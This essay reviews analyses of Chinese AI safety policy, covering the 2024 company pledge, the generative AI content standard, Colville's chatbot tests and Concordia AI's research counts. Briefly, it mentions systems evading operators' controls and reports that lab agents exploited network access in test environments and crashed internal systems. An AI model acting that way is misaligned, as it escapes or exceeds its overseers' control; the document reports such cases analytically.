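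Sheehan's main inference about the leadership came from the third plenum's call, in July 2024, for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. The call appeared in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and the control of biological risks, and the plenum dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan was therefore confident that the call did not refer to censorship. He thought it referred to large-scale threats, but was less sure which ones. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. An op-ed in the *People's Daily* called for "frontier safety technology" and controllable general-purpose models, which was much closer to Western concerns.

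The op-ed is weaker evidence than its publication in the Party's own newspaper suggests. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) identifies its author as a senior official in Jiangsu Province, a detail missing from Sheehan's article. A provincial official would be unlikely to contradict the leadership in that newspaper, but he may have been offering his own idea of what the clause should mean.

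Sheehan's headline is bolder than his analysis. He wrote of "mounting evidence" that China shares Western concerns, but acknowledged that it was still unclear which risks the Party had in mind. On policy, he suggested only that there might be room for narrow technical contact. He cited a Cold War precedent, when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations, but admitted that AI safety had no equivalent technology to share.

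#### CnAISDA and the experts behind it

Sheehan had suggested watching for a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. After CnAISDA launched in Paris, Singer and his co-authors investigated it through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and Party documents. They found that it was a coalition of existing institutions with a phone number and address at Tsinghua University. It seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and grew to over 100 employees. CnAISDA's website existed only in English, and its English name puts "safety" before "development", the reverse of the Chinese order.

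Singer and colleagues inferred from this that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, and that the government backed it mostly to take part in international discussions. But they believed that the experts who had been building towards such a body for years, Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, were sincerely concerned about catastrophic risk. Yao had made his case to Chinese audiences as well as foreign ones, which makes it harder to dismiss as diplomacy.

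There is much less evidence that these experts were influencing the leadership. The official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and to systems for monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought this suggested that the CnAISDA group might be having an effect, but they cited no participant who said so, as Sheehan could for the delivery riders. The Politburo could have got the idea elsewhere, and emergency response is a standard part of Chinese government in many fields. Singer and colleagues described the group as a minority within Chinese AI policy and said that its ability to change domestic policy was "definitively unanswered". They advised foreigners to put less effort into formal agreements and more into helping technical ideas about safety spread. Their model was the companies' safety pledge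 of December 2024, which adapted an international commitment for Chinese use.

#### Framework 2.0

That September, TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre, both under the CAC, released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a text with a clearer domestic purpose. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares it with the 2024 original. The drafters now discussed the misuse of open-source models and warned that AI could weaken demand for labour. They also went further on catastrophic risks, describing how terrorists might use AI to retrieve knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and recommending that developers keep sensitive material out of training data. An appendix called for humans to retain the final decision at critical stages, and the drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme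 situations.

Some of the remedies are weak. For flaws that spread from open-source models, the drafters recommend little more than better assessment, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. A one-click control would also be of limited use against a system that had learned to evade its operators, the case loss-of-control researchers worry about most.

Sheehan and Singer wanted to know whether the drafters were writing for foreigners or for Chinese officials and companies, because a domestic document is more likely to reflect real thinking and lead to rules. There was evidence for both. The framework came with an official English translation, and its drafters linked the first version to Xi's international initiative. But the CAC released the framework during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than a week later at the United Nations General Assembly, for which the government had a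 different AI initiative. Within four months of the first version's release, TC260 had also drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, had since taken effect. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a standard for grading risks.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework was primarily domestic, and the follow-up standards make this convincing. They don't show that the standards on catastrophic risk will come next. The framework is not binding and covers nearly thirty risks, and labelling was an easy place to start because it serves the CAC's long-standing interest in controlling information. Sheehan and Singer expected content control to remain the top priority, and judged that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They offered foreign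 governments hardly any advice, despite their paper's title.

#### Safety in parallel

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In July, Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommended what he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other did, and the two would exchange information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous capabilities. He would accept a technique that made a rival's model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, but would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures in return for looser controls on chip exports.

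The article mostly makes recommendations, but they depend on Sheehan's claim that officials in a dialogue can often tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if they don't trust its promises. This seems right, because someone who has never designed a test for biological misuse will struggle to answer detailed questions about one. But an engagement sceptic could reply that a government may fully understand a danger and still accept it in order to win. Sheehan concedes that understanding doesn't guarantee action, and that his approach might prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

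In 2024, Sheehan called mutual recognition of a common threat a prerequisite for technical engagement and said such recognition appeared closer. By 2026, his case for contact relied more on national self-interest, an argument that depends less on his reading of what Chinese leaders believe.

### Why other documents show a more competitive China

William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at CSET study what China is trying to build in its work towards general AI, drawing on scientific papers, research institutes' accounts of their own projects and government plans. They describe state-backed researchers pursuing several routes at once, including brain-inspired AI, alongside the large language models that get most of the attention abroad. A reader who started with these studies would think of AI development as a race.

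Much of the difference comes from the documents. People who write research plans have to set ambitious goals and justify their budgets, so they stress national strength and the danger of falling behind, while a risk framework has to list what could go wrong. Sheehan's selection adds to the contrast, because in 2023 he limited his study to national documents that mainly regulate AI or algorithms and left out those that promote the industry.

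The contrast is smaller when Carnegie's researchers read both kinds of document. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) begins with the 2017 national AI plan and its funding, which a history of the algorithm registry would leave out. In 2017, Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups, and American start-ups received 38 percent. Government bodies created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and the plan steered this existing system towards AI.

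Analysts can correctly describe some Chinese researchers as either builders of general AI or critics of it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for example, works on brain-inspired AI and also signed the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Chinese policy advisers often quote an old Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Safety readers who want to know how the state weighs development against security need evidence about budgets, enforcement and delayed releases, which research plans and risk frameworks don't provide.

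### Expert debate as a guide to leaders' decisions

The generative AI rules of 2023 are the best evidence that following expert debate can help predict policy. After the CAC published its strict draft in April, scholars held roundtables and published proposals to soften it, and Baidu and other companies quietly lobbied for the same changes. Sheehan described this debate in early July, shortly before the CAC issued a final version that adopted many of the suggestions. Someone who had followed the debate would have had good reason to expect milder rules.

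But the experts were pushing in a direction the leadership already favoured. ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent in June 2023. Singer and Sheehan see the episode as part of a longer cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen control to encourage growth when they feel technologically weak and tighten it when they feel strong. A forecaster who watched only the economy and the technology gap would also have predicted a milder rule in 2023.

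The cycle has limits as a forecasting tool because it rests on only three periods since 2017, which the authors identified in hindsight. They also think it has become harder to apply since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, because the leadership has been confident about technology while the economy has stayed weak, and these two conditions imply opposite policies.

Sheehan's prediction about a comprehensive AI law was less successful. He thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024, though he noted there was no firm deadline, and China still has no such law. Analysts could learn from the scholars' debate what a law might contain, but much less about whether the leadership would want one.

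The other cases show the same distinction. Journalists and sociologists added worker protections to a regulation the CAC already wanted, while Xi was calling for "common prosperity" and the state was cracking down on technology companies. Tencent changed a regulation's name. The CnAISDA group got an institution that cost little and placed no duties on developers. The CAC did put two subjects on the Central Committee's agenda, but it is a powerful Party body, not a group of concerned scientists. None of these cases shows outside experts persuading the leadership to accept a costly restriction it did not already want, as strict rules on frontier AI might require.

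*State, Society, and Market*, a study by Chen and Xu, scholars at Northeastern University London and Lancaster University, supports part of Sheehan's account. It rejects the view that Chinese AI governance is the work of a single-minded state. Chen and Xu classified laws, standards and corporate documents by the actors, norms and tools involved, and examined the protection of minors and the regulation of content. They attribute China's system against internet addiction, which began with online games in 2005 and now extends to generative AI, largely to parents who wanted stricter limits. They also point out that ByteDance put verified users under 14 into a mode that limits use to 40 minutes a day and blocks it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

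Chen and Xu use their content cases to argue that much of what China restricts has little to do with protecting the Party. In 2024 a video blogger with millions of followers pretended to have found a Chinese pupil's lost homework in Paris. The police penalized her for spreading rumours, and the major platforms then banned her permanently, which harmed her far more. Chen and Xu attribute the platforms' severity to public dislike of fakery and to advertisers who did not want to be associated with it.

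This confirmation is only partly independent, because Chen and Xu cite Sheehan on the registry and on deep synthesis. They also worked from documents and press reports, so they could not observe who persuaded whom. Some of their examples allow a less flattering reading. ByteDance, for instance, introduced its limits for children in 2021, during the crackdown on technology companies, and may have done so under pressure. Chen and Xu accept that politically sensitive subjects need separate study. They make a good case that Chinese rules reflect more than one interest, but they explain existing arrangements and do not test whether anyone could have predicted the leadership's decisions.

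Their cases also suggest why frontier risk may be harder to get on the agenda than addiction or delivery times. Officials could hear complaints from millions of parents and riders, but so far mainly scientists and policy experts have raised concerns about loss of control. Fear of losing jobs to AI is more widespread. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan finds it among ordinary people, in the policy community and, "as best as we can tell", among senior officials, who also worry about the public's anxiety itself. If the delivery riders' case is a guide, Chinese regulators will probably act on employment sooner and more forcefully than on loss of control, even though Framework 2.0 covers both.

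## One pledge read two ways: the dispute over what "AI safety" means in China

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a public pledge on AI *anquan*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment read it as evidence that Chinese and Western developers were coming to agree on safeguards. In July 2025 Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, replied that this agreement was largely imagined, because the Chinese state also uses *anquan* to mean political censorship. The main documents they argue over are public, so readers can check both writers' premises.

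### What the companies promised

CAICT's AI Industry Alliance organized the pledge. The signatories included most of China's leading model developers, among them Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. The English text of the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six parts.

In the first part, on organization, each company appoints a leader for safety and security, sets up a specialized team and manages risks throughout a model's development and use. It defines its own "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes appropriate precautions when it releases a model as open source. In the second part, on testing, the company has experts attack a model to find its failures (red-teaming) before releasing or updating it. For large models, it prioritizes testing understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare,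 finance and law.

The next two parts resemble ordinary cybersecurity. Companies promise to detect data poisoning (the deliberate corruption of training data), encrypt operational data, and stop models from leaking business secrets or private information. They also promise to monitor their hardware and software, simulate break-ins and prepare for emergencies. In the fifth part, they promise to tell the public what a model can do, where it is suitable and what its limits are. In the last part, they promise to research "frontier" safety, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, and to publish their findings.

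The companies promised nothing about political content. They also didn't mention weapons or name a level of danger at which they would stop developing a model. The closest the text comes to addressing loss of control is a promise to study "uncontrollable elements".

The pledge is voluntary, but according to Concordia AI, CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they had organized their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the two American companies' rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

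### Singer's "surprising consensus"

A month after the signing, Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, described "a surprising consensus among leading AI developers in both countries" on the need for safeguards. He compared the pledge with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others had signed around the May 2024 summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign them at the summit.

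Singer found that the two texts made similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal organization, and shared some wording. He inferred that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one. He thought this fitted a pattern in which Beijing launches a domestic project in the Party's own language before it joins an international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the declaration at Britain's AI summit in 2023. He also expected the pledge to matter within China, because an earlier pledge by the same alliance had contributed to the country's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

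Singer acknowledged that the two pledges differed. The Seoul signatories agreed to set red lines for the most serious risks and to say what they would do if a model crossed one. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Make Fresh Safety Promise at Seoul Summit* described this as a promise to pull the plug on their most advanced systems. The Chinese companies set no red lines but promised more on data, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggested that red lines might have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it welcomed AI.

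This difference weakens the claim of consensus more than Singer allowed. The red lines are the part of the Seoul text that deals specifically with catastrophe. A company worried only about bad medical advice, for instance, can still red-team a model, publish its limitations and appoint a safety team. Singer wrote that both sets of companies promised red-teaming "to identify severe threats", but the Chinese text has no such phrase. The two pledges are much closer on procedures than on the dangers those procedures are for. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also found that the Chinese pledge closely mirrored the Seoul one, though it asked whether CnAISDA was "mostly talk".

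### Colville's reply and the generative AI standard

Colville wrote just after China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. He saw a belief in convergence spreading among Western researchers and developers, and quoted Singer and Anthropic's Jack Clark. He also named Matt Sheehan, who had argued that the official meaning of *anquan* was starting to include international concerns.

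Colville's main evidence is a national standard for generative AI. He argues that the companies behind the pledge knew this standard and helped to write it, that it puts the Party's political security first, and that it is therefore a fair guide to what they meant by "AI safety and security". He dates the standard to March 2025 and attributes it to the CAC, but the cover of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025) is dated 25 April, and the formal issuers are the market regulator and the national standards administration. The misattribution does little to weaken his argument, because TC260, which proposed and manages the standard, is under the CAC.

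#### The 31 risks

The standard lists 31 risks in five categories, and violations of "core socialist values" come first, as Colville reported. To test for the risks, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least once a month. It also keeps a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering. The drafters set minimum numbers of questions and keywords for particular risks:

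| Category | Risks | Questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 20 | no minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | no minimum |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 | no minimum |

The first category includes subversion, separatism and harm to China's image. It also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which platforms in many countries restrict. The other categories include copyright, trade secrets, privacy and sex discrimination. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 400 concern core socialist values. A company could meet them with a bank in which a fifth of the questions came from the category Colville objects to, though it could add more. The keyword minimums are more lopsided,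 with 1,600 for core socialist values and 900 for discrimination.

Counting categories probably understates how political the standard is, because the wording is vague enough to be interpreted broadly. Colville found a set of sample questions that was marketed as a supplement to the standard and written partly by a body important in the drafting process. The questions present advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible forms of terrorism and extremism. The samples are not part of the standard, so they don't prove how the CAC applies it, but they are better evidence than the list alone of how people close to the drafting understood the categories.

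CSET's translators also wrote, in their note on the State Administration for Market Regulation's 2024 draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, that it mainly aimed to prevent content the Party finds objectionable. Their examples included criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, but also bullying and copyright infringement.

Colville could have made the stronger point that none of the standard's 31 risks concerns loss of control or help with weapons. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the standard's February 2024 forerunner, had warned of such dangers separately from its own list of 31 risks, but the May draft dropped the warning and the final standard did not restore it. The omission may partly reflect the standard's focus on services that can shape public opinion or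 mobilize people, which would have led its drafters to concentrate on what chatbots tell the public. That focus can't fully explain the omission, because the February document also supported the filing of public services and still included the warning.

#### The question bank and the companies' input

Colville wrote that the standard "specifically requires" the question bank. This slightly overstates the legal position, because the figure of 2,000 appears in an appendix marked "for reference", and the main text mentions a question bank only as an example of a measure companies may take. But the main text requires at least 90 percent of a model's output to be free of all 31 risks, and the suggested way to measure this is to draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* explains that the 2024 draft gave guidelines on the documents developers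 must submit when they apply for a licence. A company that wants approval therefore has good reason to build the bank. CSET thought that fierce competition and the rapid release of new models might make the standard's stricter measures hard to enforce.

Colville counted ten of the 17 signatories among those who had input. The standard's list of drafting organizations includes 11 signatories or their affiliates: Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Ant, iFlytek, DeepSeek, 360, China Mobile, China Telecom, 01.AI and MiniMax. Zhipu and SenseTime had helped draft the February 2024 document, which brings the total to 13. The signatories very likely knew what regulators wanted from their chatbots.

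It is less clear that they meant the same thing when they signed the pledge. A list of drafters doesn't show what each one contributed, and companies have a commercial reason to help write rules they will have to follow. CAICT, which ran the pledge, is not on the list. Colville also connects the two documents through red-teaming, which he says the standard requires. The Chinese text doesn't use the term, although its question bank serves a similar purpose.

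Colville adds that two scientists who had input into the standards had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He takes this as a further sign that the standards reflect how China understands "AI safety". It also suggests that some people work on both content rules and the risks that foreign researchers care about, which makes it harder to treat those working on each as rival camps.

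### Three chatbots and one question

Colville then tested three recent models from companies that had signed the pledge: Zhipu's GLM-4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-R1-0528. He asked each model, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a topic listed under "undermining national unity" in the sample questions.

Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named no programmes and gave stock statements about the government's work to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but added praise for official efforts and a reminder about national unity. Colville also asked Zhipu's model about democratization in Taiwan, and it answered that no such process existed.

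The stock answers fit the standard better than flat refusals would have. Under the standard, companies keep one bank of questions that a model should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of the second bank in testing. Both banks cover every language the service supports, so developers have to train a model to discuss sensitive subjects acceptably in English as well as Chinese.

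The test shows that political shaping can persist in English answers from models made by companies that signed the pledge. DeepSeek's answer came through OpenRouter, an outside provider, so a filter on DeepSeek's own website can't explain it. But one question isn't enough to show how often this happens, and a model may answer differently when asked again. The test also can't isolate the influence of the standard, which did not take effect until November 2025. The answers may come from earlier requirements or from the Chinese material in the models' training data.

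More importantly, Colville tested whether Chinese models repeat the official line on political topics, which his opponents don't dispute. A model's answers about Xinjiang don't show whether it would help someone make a pathogen, or whether its developer has checked. To test whether the concern about catastrophic risk is real, he would have needed to ask dangerous questions as well as political ones, and preferably to ask Western models the same questions for comparison.

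### From a shared word to a shared concern

Colville writes that scientists and policymakers on both sides "are right to seek dialogue" on catastrophic risk, and he never claims that Chinese concern about it is fake. But he also calls the convergence "imagined", which could easily lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that there is no shared concern because *anquan* includes censorship. A government can censor chatbots and fear engineered diseases at the same time, and may have the same ministry work on both.

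To support the stronger conclusion, Colville would need to show that the companies had political content in mind when they signed. The evidence is mostly against this. The pledge contains no content rules, and it most closely resembles the Seoul text. For examples of how to evaluate risk, CAICT pointed the companies to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose frameworks have nothing to do with core socialist values.

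A better argument for his side would be that political control crowds out other safety work. A company can't legally launch a chatbot in China until it has satisfied the CAC, and the standard sets numerical targets for content but none for dangerous capabilities. The safety team each company promised may therefore spend most of its time on the 31 risks, even if its members sincerely worry about others. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai in 2026 that leading laboratories treat safety largely as a matter of compliance, which is consistent with this argument. Confirming it would require figures on staff and budgets, which neither Colville nor Singer offers.

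Colville ends by citing Benjamin Hilton, who writes on AI safety strategy and counts authoritarian governments' use of AI to control information and shape opinion among the technology's catastrophic risks. On this view, a model that passes the Chinese tests can be more dangerous as a result. Many safety researchers would accept that, and it is a good reason not to adopt Beijing's definition. But the argument concerns what should count as safe, and it does not show whether Chinese engineers also worry about losing control of their systems.

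The Carnegie authors have addressed information control in other work. Sheehan made it central to his history of the algorithm rules, and in their later paper on Framework 2.0, he and Singer expected it to remain the top priority. But Singer's article on the pledge does not mention censorship, so readers who knew only that article would have missed an important part of what Chinese companies do in the name of safety. Neither Singer nor Sheehan is known to have replied directly to Colville.

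Colville also makes Singer's claim sound broader than it was. He quotes the phrase "strong similarity" as a description of how Chinese and international AI communities think, whereas Singer used it to compare the pledge with international efforts of the same kind. Singer invited the misreading by treating similar promises as evidence of a "consensus" among the people who made them.

### One concept, two concepts or a broad one

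Part of the dispute is about what *anquan* means. The word might mean a single thing wherever officials and companies apply it to AI. It might have several unrelated meanings, like the English word "bank". Or it might refer to a broad idea, something like protection from harm, that covers censorship, hacking and catastrophe.

Neither the Party's meaning of *anquan* nor the Western one fits both the pledge and the standard. If the word meant only political security, the pledge should reflect the rules on content, but it doesn't. If it meant what Western researchers mean by AI safety, the standard would be very hard to explain. Clark's statement that China cares about "the same safety risks as us" comes close to the Western reading, and the list of 31 risks is good evidence against it.

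The case for two separate meanings is stronger, because translators do have to choose between them. The State Administration for Market Regulation standard's drafters used "security" in their own English title. CSET translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) and explained that the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. Within the document, CSET chose the word by context, translating *anquan* as "safety" in the heading on training a model and as "security" in the heading on separating the model's training and operating environments.

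This distinction works well for hackers and accidents but not for censorship. When a chatbot criticizes the Party, nobody has attacked it, and an engineer might say it was working as intended. ChinaTalk's term "content security" is useful because it describes the standard without putting it in either category.

The pledge's drafters didn't separate the two meanings either. In July 2025 CnAISDA published a revised version in Chinese and English, which the Chinese cybersecurity site Secrss (2025) reprinted. The English text from December had promised "safety teams". The revised one promises "security and safety teams", while the Chinese has just one word, *anquan*. The drafters could have chosen either "safety" or "security" for each clause, but they did so only where another noun settled the meaning, as in "data security".

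The broad concept fits the evidence best. TC260's February 2024 document put core socialist values, copyright, self-replicating AI and chemical weapons under the same heading, though in different sections. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, which introduces a companion draft on training data, noted that the draft's definition of safety included people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation and the censorship of criticism of the Party. In January 2026, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report on governing AI *anquan*, said that AI *anquan* involves more complex risks and less mature defences than network and data *anquan*.

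Other Chinese institutions use the word just as broadly. Concordia AI reported that a Politburo study session in February 2025 placed AI risks under public security, alongside natural disasters, food and drugs, and cybersecurity. It also summarized an essay from a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. The essay listed deepfakes, cyberattacks, and China developing more slowly than other countries among AI's risks to national security, and recommended preventing the misuse of AI for biological and nuclear weapons. An official who holds this view could sincerely agree with a Western researcher about biological weapons while defending both censorship and faster development as matters of *anquan*.

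If this is right, Sheehan's claim that the official meaning had begun to include catastrophic risks is compatible with most of what Colville found. The remaining disagreement is about priorities, which readers can't determine from the word *anquan* alone. They learn little from a promise to improve AI *anquan* unless they know which harm it covers.

The revised pledge still has *anquan* ("safety" or "security") in its Chinese title, but its commitments have changed. It is stronger on misuse, with a new promise to assess the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and prevent it in high-risk situations. This brings the text closer to Western worries about weapons and cyberattacks, though it names neither. It also adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation. But it is weaker on loss of control, because it drops the December promise to study "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

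## Counts of papers, surveys and tests of Chinese models

Concordia AI avoids part of the argument over *anquan* by choosing a definition before counting research. It has published its main report four times, in October 2023, May 2024, 2025 and July 2026, and uses it to track how much research on frontier AI risk comes out of China. The second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), leaves out most security research, including work on protecting trained models from theft and on autonomous weapons, but counts research on stopping people from using a model to make chemical weapons.

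### Which papers count

For that edition, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from April 2023 to May 2024. A paper qualified if Chinese authors had contributed substantially and it studied frontier models, mainly large models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia AI sorted the papers into categories adapted from the American safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Alignment, the largest category, covers ways to control what AI systems are inclined to do. Robustness covers how systems cope with attacks, and monitoring covers ways to detect dangerous abilities or explain a model's inner workings. "Systemic safety" covers wider risks such as cyberattacks and scientific misuse. Concordia AI shares the list of papers, so readers can check its classifications.

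The categories are wider than the phrase "frontier AI safety" suggests. Systemic safety includes work on chemical misuse as well as watermarking and deepfake detection, which serve the CAC's interest in controlling information. FLAMES, a test introduced in one of the monitoring papers, checks whether models are harmless and whether they respect Chinese values such as harmony. The categories are therefore ambiguous in the way *anquan* is, though less so, and a reader who wants to know how many papers deal with catastrophe has to count them from the list.

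Concordia AI found little research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and attributed this partly to the restriction to frontier models, since much interpretability work uses smaller ones. The restriction may also make the count rise even when the amount of safety research does not. For example, a laboratory that publishes ten robustness papers every year would go from two qualifying papers to nine if two used large models in 2023 and nine did in 2026.

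Concordia AI identifies the main research groups by their "anchor authors", the last two or three names on each paper, because senior researchers who guided the work usually come last. A group makes the list if at least one of its members is an anchor author on three or more frontier safety papers. The October 2023 list had 13 groups and the 2024 list had 11, although the monthly number of papers had more than doubled. Concordia AI had made its criteria stricter. It dropped five groups with too few recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua University and added four.

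"Chinese" is a loose label here too. The list includes Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers worked in the United States.

Concordia AI also tried to assess quality. Eight of the 11 groups had an anchor author who had won or been a candidate for a best-paper award at a major conference, or who appeared in a Stanford ranking of the most-cited 2 percent of scientists in their field. Concordia AI concluded that the groups' future safety research was likely to be good. But both honours reward a whole career, much of which may be unrelated to safety, and Concordia AI calls them incomplete and lagging measures. It also encourages readers to judge the papers for themselves, which is a better test.

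### Growth from 2023 to 2026

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives two later figures from the July 2026 edition, which extend the series to three years:

| Period | Papers per month | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from about April 2023 | 6 | average |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 | average |
| June 2025 | about 36 | single month |
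| April 2026 | 57 | single month |

At face value, monthly output almost quadrupled between early 2024 and April 2026, growing by roughly 90 percent a year up to June 2025 and about 75 percent a year after that. The slowdown may not be real, because averages smooth out busy and quiet months, while a single month can coincide with a conference deadline.

The comparison also depends on Concordia AI having kept its 2024 rules, especially for research groups, because the threshold for including them had already changed once. The 2026 edition identifies 28 key groups, up from 11, and 20 of the 28 are at universities. The increase indicates growth only if a group still needed an author with three papers in a year to qualify.

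A growing count also needs to be compared with Chinese AI research as a whole, which has been expanding. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026) summarizes Stanford University's annual AI Index, which found that China had increased its volume of AI publications. Chinese work also made up 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. These figures show growth but don't include monthly totals, so the example below uses invented totals.

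Suppose Chinese researchers published 1,000 papers a month on large models in early 2024 and 2,000 in April 2026. The 57 safety papers in April 2026 would then be almost 2.9 percent of the total, up from 1.5 percent, which would be a real shift of attention. If the total had instead reached 4,000, safety's share would have slipped to 1.4 percent, and safety research would only have roughly kept up with everything else. At a total of 3,800, the share would not have changed.

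A comparison with the West has the same problem. If Western researchers had gone from 60 qualifying papers a month to 300, China's share of the combined total would have fallen from 20 percent to 16 percent, even though its output almost quadrupled. If they had reached only 120, China's share would have risen to about a third. Concordia AI's series is consistent with either case because it covers only papers with Chinese authors. A comparison would also need a rule for joint papers by Chinese and Western scientists, which would otherwise be counted on both sides.

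### Papers, money and company practice

Even a rising share would be weak evidence of what companies do, as the 2024 edition's chapter on industry shows. In it, Concordia AI looked at what Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu and DeepSeek had disclosed about their new models. The three developers described making models follow people's intentions and avoid toxic content, but not testing for frontier risks. DeepSeek discussed no safety benchmark in its paper on its V2 model. Ant Group claimed that nearly 20 percent of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics, but Concordia AI could not verify this.

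The research firm SemiAnalysis later reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm found published safety results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results published by launch. It counted results for a named model, on anything from toxicity to dangerous capabilities, but not general claims that a company had tested its model.

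The percentage probably makes the companies look worse than they are. An average of 95 models per company must include many minor versions, and companies may test privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, although the largest of them publish safety reports for some major launches. Its finding about the most capable models is more telling. Although Chinese scientists were by then publishing dozens of safety papers a month, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

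Chinese companies do disclose some problems elsewhere. Alex Colville, who has since moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers there for accidents involving AI agents. His *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that agents had exploited network access their test environments allowed and sometimes crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. These disclosures would probably not count as safety-test results under SemiAnalysis's definition, and a technical paper about a new model would not normally count as safety research either.

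The paper count is also a poor guide to money or careers. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety groups in China have almost no funding. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which accounts for about one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, has a mission much wider than safety. At other institutions, a professor can raise the count by adding a safety project to other work, without anyone having a permanent job in the field.

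### What the public and experts think

Concordia AI has much less data on public opinion. For its 2024 edition, it found just one new relevant poll in six months, which the state-backed news outlet *The Paper* conducted that March. In the poll, 63 percent of respondents agreed that continued development of AI might lead to loss of control.

More than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35, which could have shifted the result considerably. For example, if 70 percent of younger people and 49 percent of older people agreed, a sample that was two-thirds young would show 63 percent agreement, compared with 56 percent if it were two-thirds older.

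The wording is a bigger problem. The poll left the meaning of "loss of control" unclear, so one person may have pictured a machine that resists its operators and another a government that can't keep up with technology companies. People can also agree that something "might" happen while thinking it very unlikely. The poll had no question about how respondents would weigh the dangers of AI against its benefits.

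Concordia AI thought the Chinese public still seemed to see more benefit than risk in AI, and to believe both that frontier AI could cause human extinction and that people could control the risks. It marked these conclusions as uncertain because no poll had a fully representative sample, and the polls on frontier risks were the least representative.

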